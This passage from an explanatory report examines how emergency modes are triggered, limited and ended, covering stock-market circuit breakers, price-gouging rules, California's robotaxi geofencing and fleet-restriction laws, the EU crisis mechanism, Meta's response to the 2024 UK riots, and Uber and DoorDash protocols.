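The bound also covers only the kinds of emergency from which the organizers choose their drills. Let q be the share of real emergencies unlike any of them. Since the system might fail in every one of those, the most that the drills can establish is roughly

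overall failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

With 300 clean drills and q at 10 percent, the limit is 10.9 percent. Ten times as many drills would reduce it only to 10.1 percent. To lower it further, the company has to think of new kinds of emergency, or build a fallback that works whatever has gone wrong, such as parking clear of traffic when nobody answers.

Drills can't measure q, but past incidents give a rough estimate of it. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a city has recorded 20 robotaxi emergencies and 4 of them were each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 4/20, or 20 percent. The estimate depends on how finely the incidents are sorted. It also assumes that future emergencies will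 be as varied as past ones, which a new technology or a changing climate could make untrue.

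## Laws and company protocols for declaring an emergency

A real blackout, unlike a drill, has no planned start, so there has to be a rule for deciding when an emergency has begun. Under existing rules, an emergency begins when a measurement reaches a preset number, or when a public official or the company itself declares one. The choice among these affects how quickly the emergency mode starts and what kinds of mistakes occur.

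### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic triggers for decades. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which stop all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and at 20 percent the market closes for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent rule applies.

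In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four different days, triggering a halt in trading each time. It never reached the 13 percent fall that would have triggered a second halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the circuit breakers had worked as intended. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and we can't know how far the index would have fallen without the halts.

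China's stock market circuit breaker took effect in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. On January 4 the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon, and the market closed for the day within about six minutes of trading resuming. On January 7 the index reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening, and the market closed a minute or two after the halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

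One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell before a halt locks them in. Suppose a share trades at 95, trading will halt if the price reaches 93, and a trader thinks the price is equally likely to rise to 97 or fall to 93. Waiting is worth 95 on average, the same as selling now. But if being locked in overnight costs the trader another 4, waiting is worth only (97 + 89) / 2 = 93, so it is better to sell. When many traders do this, their selling pushes the price towards 93.

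The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this effect in a 1994 model. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, later modelled a market in which prices become more volatile near the threshold and are more likely to reach it. The evidence from real markets is mixed. China's regulator blamed a magnet effect, and its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders coming out of one halt knew the next was close. But investors were also worried about a weakening currency and poor economic data, and prices dropped sharply again later that month without the breaker. The US working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020.

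Announcing an emergency trigger based on people's behaviour may change that behaviour. If a delivery app announces that it will close when its backlog reaches a certain size, customers may rush to order first, which sends more couriers out just before the worst of the storm. Triggers based on smoke or floodwater avoid this problem because an app's threshold has no effect on a fire or flood.

Exchanges also pause trading in individual shares, which can cause a different problem. On August 24, 2015, they did so 1,278 times, affecting 471 shares and funds. Traders couldn't reliably value a fund while some of the shares it held were paused, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Each pause was reasonable for the share concerned, much as each robotaxi in the San Francisco blackout had a reason to wait.

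### Price limits

Price-gouging laws usually take effect when an official declares an emergency. In California, once the president, the governor or a local government declares one, sellers of essentials, including transport, generally can't charge more than 10 percent above their earlier price. The limit lasts 30 days unless officials extend it. Relying on a declaration works for a wildfire that burns for a week, but an attack like the one at London Bridge can be over before anyone declares an emergency.

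New York's law can take effect faster, but its price limit is vaguer. It forbids "unconscionably excessive" prices for essentials during an abnormal disruption of the market. *Emergency in New York?*, by the Fortune journalist Snyder (2014), says such disruptions include severe weather, war and anything else that leads the governor to declare an emergency. A storm can therefore bring the law into force without a declaration, but sellers then have to judge for themselves whether it applies.

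Uber's agreement with the state's attorney general in July 2014 replaced the vague limit with a formula. Uber takes the highest price it charged on each of the previous 60 days, discards the top three and uses the fourth as its cap. If the highest daily multipliers were 4.1, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9, the cap would be 2.9, and a ride that normally costs $20 could cost up to $58. The same ride could cost up to $22 under a 10 percent limit and $20 under Nevada's ban on surge pricing.

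Software can calculate this cap in advance. One night of very high fares, such as New Year's Eve, doesn't raise it, but four such nights do, so the cap could be higher for an emergency in early January than for the same emergency in March. The 10 percent rule is hard to apply to fares that change by the minute, because the price just before the emergency may already have included a rush-hour surge.

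Uber also said it would adopt a similar policy across the United States and give its commission during disasters to the Red Cross. No study seems to have measured how the New York formula affects waiting times. Evidence from Nevada suggests that a tight cap causes shortages, which is an argument for New York's looser one.

### Ordering robotaxis out of an area

Since July 1, 2026, California dispatchers, police officers and firefighters have been able to order a driverless fleet out of an area, which is called geofencing. The official sends the company a location, such as a street address, and an initial duration. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area, according to the statute on the legal database Counsel Stack. It must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilize a car or have it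 moved.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, but the cars may take much longer to leave. A car half a mile from the boundary needs 3 minutes at 10 miles an hour and 15 minutes at 2 miles an hour. In the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo was blocking Grant Avenue 11 minutes after the city asked companies to avoid the area. An instruction within two minutes might have kept a moving car away but would not have freed one already stuck.

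A company also has up to 30 business days to set up the channel after an agency asks to use it. An agency that first asked on July 1 might have had to wait until mid-August, long after the Fourth of July gridlock.

The order can also take away transport from people who need it. If officials close a whole evacuation zone to robotaxis, residents without cars can't use them to get out, because the statute has no exception for pickups. Officials could avoid this by closing only the burning blocks, or by letting robotaxis in from the safe side.

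Companies that ignore an order risk having their permits restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). There seems to be no public record of an emergency order under this law, so nobody outside the companies and agencies can say how fast cars leave or how often orders are mistaken.

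The closest example is a planned restriction for Fleet Week in October 2026, when San Francisco kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio and large parts of the Marina District and the Embarcadero. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the city had never done this for Fleet Week before, though it commonly does so for other large events. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, places the limits at Lombard Street in the Marina and Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf.

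Both accounts predate the main weekend, so they don't show whether the restriction worked. Even smooth traffic would have been weak evidence that it did, because the city also added public transport and urged people not to drive. Officials also had months to plan for an air show, whereas the emergency law applies to sudden, unexpected events.

### Restricting a fleet in steps

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a robotaxi company that broke its rules. After Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department didn't want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts this history and lists the department's new powers. The department can now limit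 a fleet's size, restrict the hours, areas, types of road or weather in which it operates, or require a person in the car.

In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo connected the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order narrows the cars' operational design domain but leaves the rest of the service running, so it is a form of graceful degradation imposed by a regulator.

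The regulations also require companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports could supply much of the evidence that was missing after the blackout, but the definition covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove off would not appear in the reports. Waymo said over 96 percent of its 1,593 stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 64 would have qualified.

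Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. Companies need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The state law behind these rules lets regulators restrict or suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. Firefighters can learn from a response plan how to move a stopped car, but that alone doesn't get hundreds of cars out of an area.

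### San Francisco's proposals and the new state law

On July 16, 2026, after the Fourth of July gridlock, Mayor Lurie asked the state to require proof that robotaxis can handle large crowds and changing traffic before companies deploy them at major events. The city can't impose this itself because state agencies regulate driverless cars, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). A city supervisor also proposed fining companies whose cars interfere with emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The city does not appear to have adopted those fines.

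The state has since passed similar ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on September 30, and most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2028. The final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, requires companies to:

- acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes
- notify local emergency dispatchers at once when a failure affects much of the fleet
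- send a technician immediately when an emergency official asks for one
- give the DMV quarterly records of response times, which the department must summarize in public

A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes are counted from when an official requests a technician, so the time a dispatcher spends on hold, even 53 minutes, may not count. In August 2025 a driverless car became stranded beside an active grass fire near Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* cites this incident as a reason for the law, but the car might not have incurred the penalty.

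Conklin (2026) argues in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that cities supported the bill because existing law didn't require companies to send anyone to the scene, which left local crews to deal with stalled cars. The industry's trade association objected that California's other new rules were just taking effect and that legislators should first see how they worked. The Reason Foundation called the April draft rigid in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), and preferred standards that specify a result and let companies decide how to achieve it.

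Some of these objections were reasonable. The June draft required at least one remote assistant for every five passenger cars. For 3,000 cars, that would mean 600 assistants on duty instead of Waymo's 70 or so. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) cites research by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervised best with five to seven vehicles and interfered needlessly with only three. But those people watched their vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants only answer requests.

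In the earlier blackout example, one assistant for every five cars would have prevented a backlog but left most assistants idle on ordinary days. The committee also doubted that companies could meet a fixed arrival time for technicians in unpredictable traffic.

The final law requires a company to have enough staff to respond immediately, without setting a staffing ratio, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it identifies in its own planning and hazard analysis. This is closer to what the critics wanted, but the required capacity could be far too small if the company leaves a citywide blackout out of its analysis. The duty to respond immediately also doesn't apply when a wider phone network failure cuts the cars off, and such a failure may have been part of the trouble on July 4.

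The law doesn't include the readiness test that Lurie requested. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill that would give officials nationwide a geofencing process and a 24-hour hotline, and would have the federal road safety agency write emergency standards. The bill as announced had no money to train emergency crews. Waymo said it supports a federal framework, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

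### The EU's crisis mechanism

The European Commission can also require changes to a news feed during a crisis, which Article 36 of the Digital Services Act defines as an extraordinary event that seriously threatens public security or health in the EU or a large part of it. The Commission can require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to take proportionate measures against it. The platforms choose the measures and report on them.

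The Commission can act only after a board of national regulators recommends it. This requirement makes a hasty or partisan order less likely, but it is poorly suited to a rumour that peaks within a day. Article 48 of the same law provides for voluntary protocols under which platforms could display official information prominently and name a contact for emergencies. These could work faster because the parties would have agreed on the details beforehand. The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 36 so far, so its effects are unknown.

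### Meta and the UK riots

Meta, the owner of Facebook, decides for itself when its platforms should enter an emergency mode. Its 2022 Crisis Policy Protocol lets staff add restrictions and monitor posts more closely in places at risk. *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), by the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions, examines how Meta used the protocol after the Southport murders.

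| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 29 | A teenager murders three girls in Southport. |
| July 30 | Police dispute the rumours about the killer at noon. The riots begin. |
| July 31 | A Facebook post calls on people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants live. |
| August 4 | Another post gives the time and place of a protest in Newcastle, with an image of a giant man chasing Muslims. |
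| August 6 | Meta designates the whole UK a temporary high-risk location. |
| August 7 | The riots end. |
| August 20 | The designation ends. |

Meta therefore took a week from the first riot to make the designation. The designation let it remove any call to bring weapons to a place in the UK or to force entry to high-risk locations. Meta told the board that it had activated the wider protocol in August but did not give the exact date. The board concluded that both steps came too late.

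The riots ended the day after the designation, but police had been arresting rioters for days, so the timing is poor evidence that the designation worked. The board's belief that earlier action would have been more effective is plausible, but it is based on judgement and three posts with few views, not on a measurement.

Users had reported all three posts, but Meta's automated systems left them up, and no person reviewed them until the board chose the cases. Meta acted faster on a false name that was circulating for the killer. It said fact-checkers labelled several posts containing the name and it reduced their visibility within hours. Meta has since begun replacing fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. X already had such a system during the riots. The board cites an analysis of 1,060 posts from five accounts that spread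 false information, which found that only one of the posts had a note.

The board recommended that Meta choose core criteria that would activate the protocol immediately, alone or in set combinations, and that it reassess its measures throughout a crisis. At the time, Meta had a list of conditions that might or might not lead to activation. The board didn't specify the criteria, but one possible combination is that police publicly deny a rumour about a killing and a crowd then attacks a place connected with the rumour. Both had happened by the end of July 30, seven days before the designation.

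Meta said in its response, *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), that it was still assessing whether this was feasible. It wanted to balance speed with consistency and the flexibility to adapt. That concern is legitimate, since fixed criteria will sometimes be met when nothing serious follows. But if the first step is only to have people review reported posts from the area, Meta can tolerate many false alarms.

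Meta also described some of the signals its operations staff weigh before designating a crisis, including a rise in user reports and gaps in the company's ability to enforce its rules. Both can lag behind events in a way that a police statement or news coverage of a riot does not. People report a rumour only after they have seen it, and a system that wrongly clears a violent post may not record the mistake as a gap.

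### Uber and DoorDash

Uber's staff can switch off surge pricing by hand, and they have generally done so faster since the Sydney siege. After a gunman shot passengers on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, Uber turned off surge pricing near the scene, capped fares across New York and offered refunds. Staff can respond to an attack before any official declares an emergency, but only after they hear of it, which took nearly an hour in the London Bridge attack.

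The delivery app DoorDash has more steps to choose from. DoorDash (2026) describes a Severe Weather Protocol that draws on live weather data, guidance from local authorities and signs of trouble in its service, such as delays and cancellations. Staff can then warn couriers, switch an area to customer pickup only, or suspend service there. DoorDash uses the protocol regularly, activating it in more than 500 locations in 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how many areas should have closed but stayed open, or how many couriers were hurt before a suspension. DoorDash hasn't published the thresholds for each step.

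Limiting orders to pickup protects couriers by making customers travel instead. This makes sense in a dense city where people can walk to a restaurant on snowy streets, as DoorDash intends, but less sense in a suburb where everyone has to drive.

When DoorDash considers bad weather safe enough for deliveries, it may also charge customers an extra fee, all of which goes to couriers. The company has to decide whether a storm calls for the fee, which brings more couriers out, or a suspension, which keeps them at home. If the storm is getting worse, the fee could draw couriers onto the roads shortly before DoorDash suspends deliveries. A simple safeguard would be to stop charging the fee once forecasters issue a severe warning, even if the roads are still clear.

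Delivery companies that close early can lose business to those that stay open, as may have happened in New York's blizzard of February 2026. An official order that covers every delivery app would prevent this.

### Misuse of emergency powers

Officials who can order robotaxis away from a fire could use the same power to keep them away from a protest. California defines an emergency as a sudden event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services, so a large march that blocks buses might qualify. The law's list of officials who can send an order is open-ended, and the law doesn't require them to publish their orders or justify them afterwards.

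In August 2011, San Francisco's regional rail system, BART, switched off mobile phone service in some of its stations to disrupt a planned protest, and said it was protecting passengers on crowded platforms. After an outcry, it adopted a policy that limited shutdowns to extraordinary circumstances. There is no evidence that anyone has misused a robotaxi order in this way, but such evidence would be hard to find without a public record of the orders.

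Someone could also clear the streets of robotaxis or strand their passengers by forging an order. The statute leaves the details of the channel to companies and agencies. From 2028, companies will have to acknowledge each message to the official who requested it. If they send the acknowledgement to a contact already on file, a dispatcher who never sent an order would learn of the forgery within minutes.

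Emergency powers over feeds are more dangerous, because a government may describe criticism of itself as a threat to public order. When EU negotiators added the crisis mechanism in 2022, civil liberties groups warned that it would let the Commission declare an emergency on its own. The final text added a time limit and a requirement for a recommendation from the regulators. In July 2023, after riots in France, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton suggested that platforms could be banned if they failed to remove calls for revolt. Dozens of organizations objected, and Breton later wrote that the law didn't allow arbitrary blocking.

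One safeguard is to limit what an emergency mode can do. A rule that slows every fast-spreading post for six hours is harder to turn against one political side than a list of forbidden claims, though it also slows accurate warnings. Facebook's 63 temporary changes in 2020 are less reassuring, because outsiders could study their effect only long afterwards. Publishing when each measure starts and ends, and its general type, would let outsiders scrutinize it without showing people how to evade it.

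### How an emergency mode ends

Rules for ending an emergency differ even more than rules for starting one:

| Emergency mode | How it ends |
|---|---|
| US trading halt | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day if the fall reaches 20 percent |
| California price limit | After 30 days, unless officials extend it |
| California robotaxi order | When its stated duration runs out, unless an official extends it |
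| DMV restriction on a fleet | The company asks the DMV to lift it, with data on how it has fixed the problem |
| EU crisis order | After at most three months, with a possible extension of up to three more |
| Meta's designation of the UK | After two weeks, by Meta's decision |
| DoorDash suspension | When the company judges that it is safe |

An automatic end date prevents an emergency power from becoming permanent, but the power can expire while the emergency continues. Suppose a dispatcher closes an area to robotaxis for two hours and the fire burns for five. Someone then has to remember to extend the order on a very busy night. If nobody does, cars may drive back towards the fire. The company could reduce this risk by messaging the dispatcher 15 minutes before the order expires and keeping its cars out until it gets an answer.

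Whether an emergency measure should end by default therefore depends on whether ending it too early is worse than ending it too late. If a street stays closed to robotaxis for an extra hour, some people have a longer walk, so the closure should continue until someone confirms that the street is safe. Limits on what people can post should end automatically, because the officials or companies who imposed them may have reasons to keep them.

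An automatic trigger also needs different thresholds for starting and stopping. Suppose an app suspends deliveries when floodwater reaches 30 centimetres and reopens when it drops below that level. If successive readings are 28, 31, 29, 32, 29 and 31, the app switches five times, and couriers may set out during each brief reopening. If it instead reopens only below 15 centimetres, it switches once.

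Reopening can start a new rush if everyone returns together. On January 7, 2016, China's stock market halted trading for 15 minutes to give traders time to reconsider, but it closed again almost as soon as it reopened. A robotaxi fleet that releases hundreds of waiting cars at once could also jam the streets it has just cleared. The operator could release a tenth of the cars first and check that they get through before releasing the rest. DoorDash has begun surveying couriers in its app before it reopens an area. Couriers can report blocked roads that the weather data don't show.
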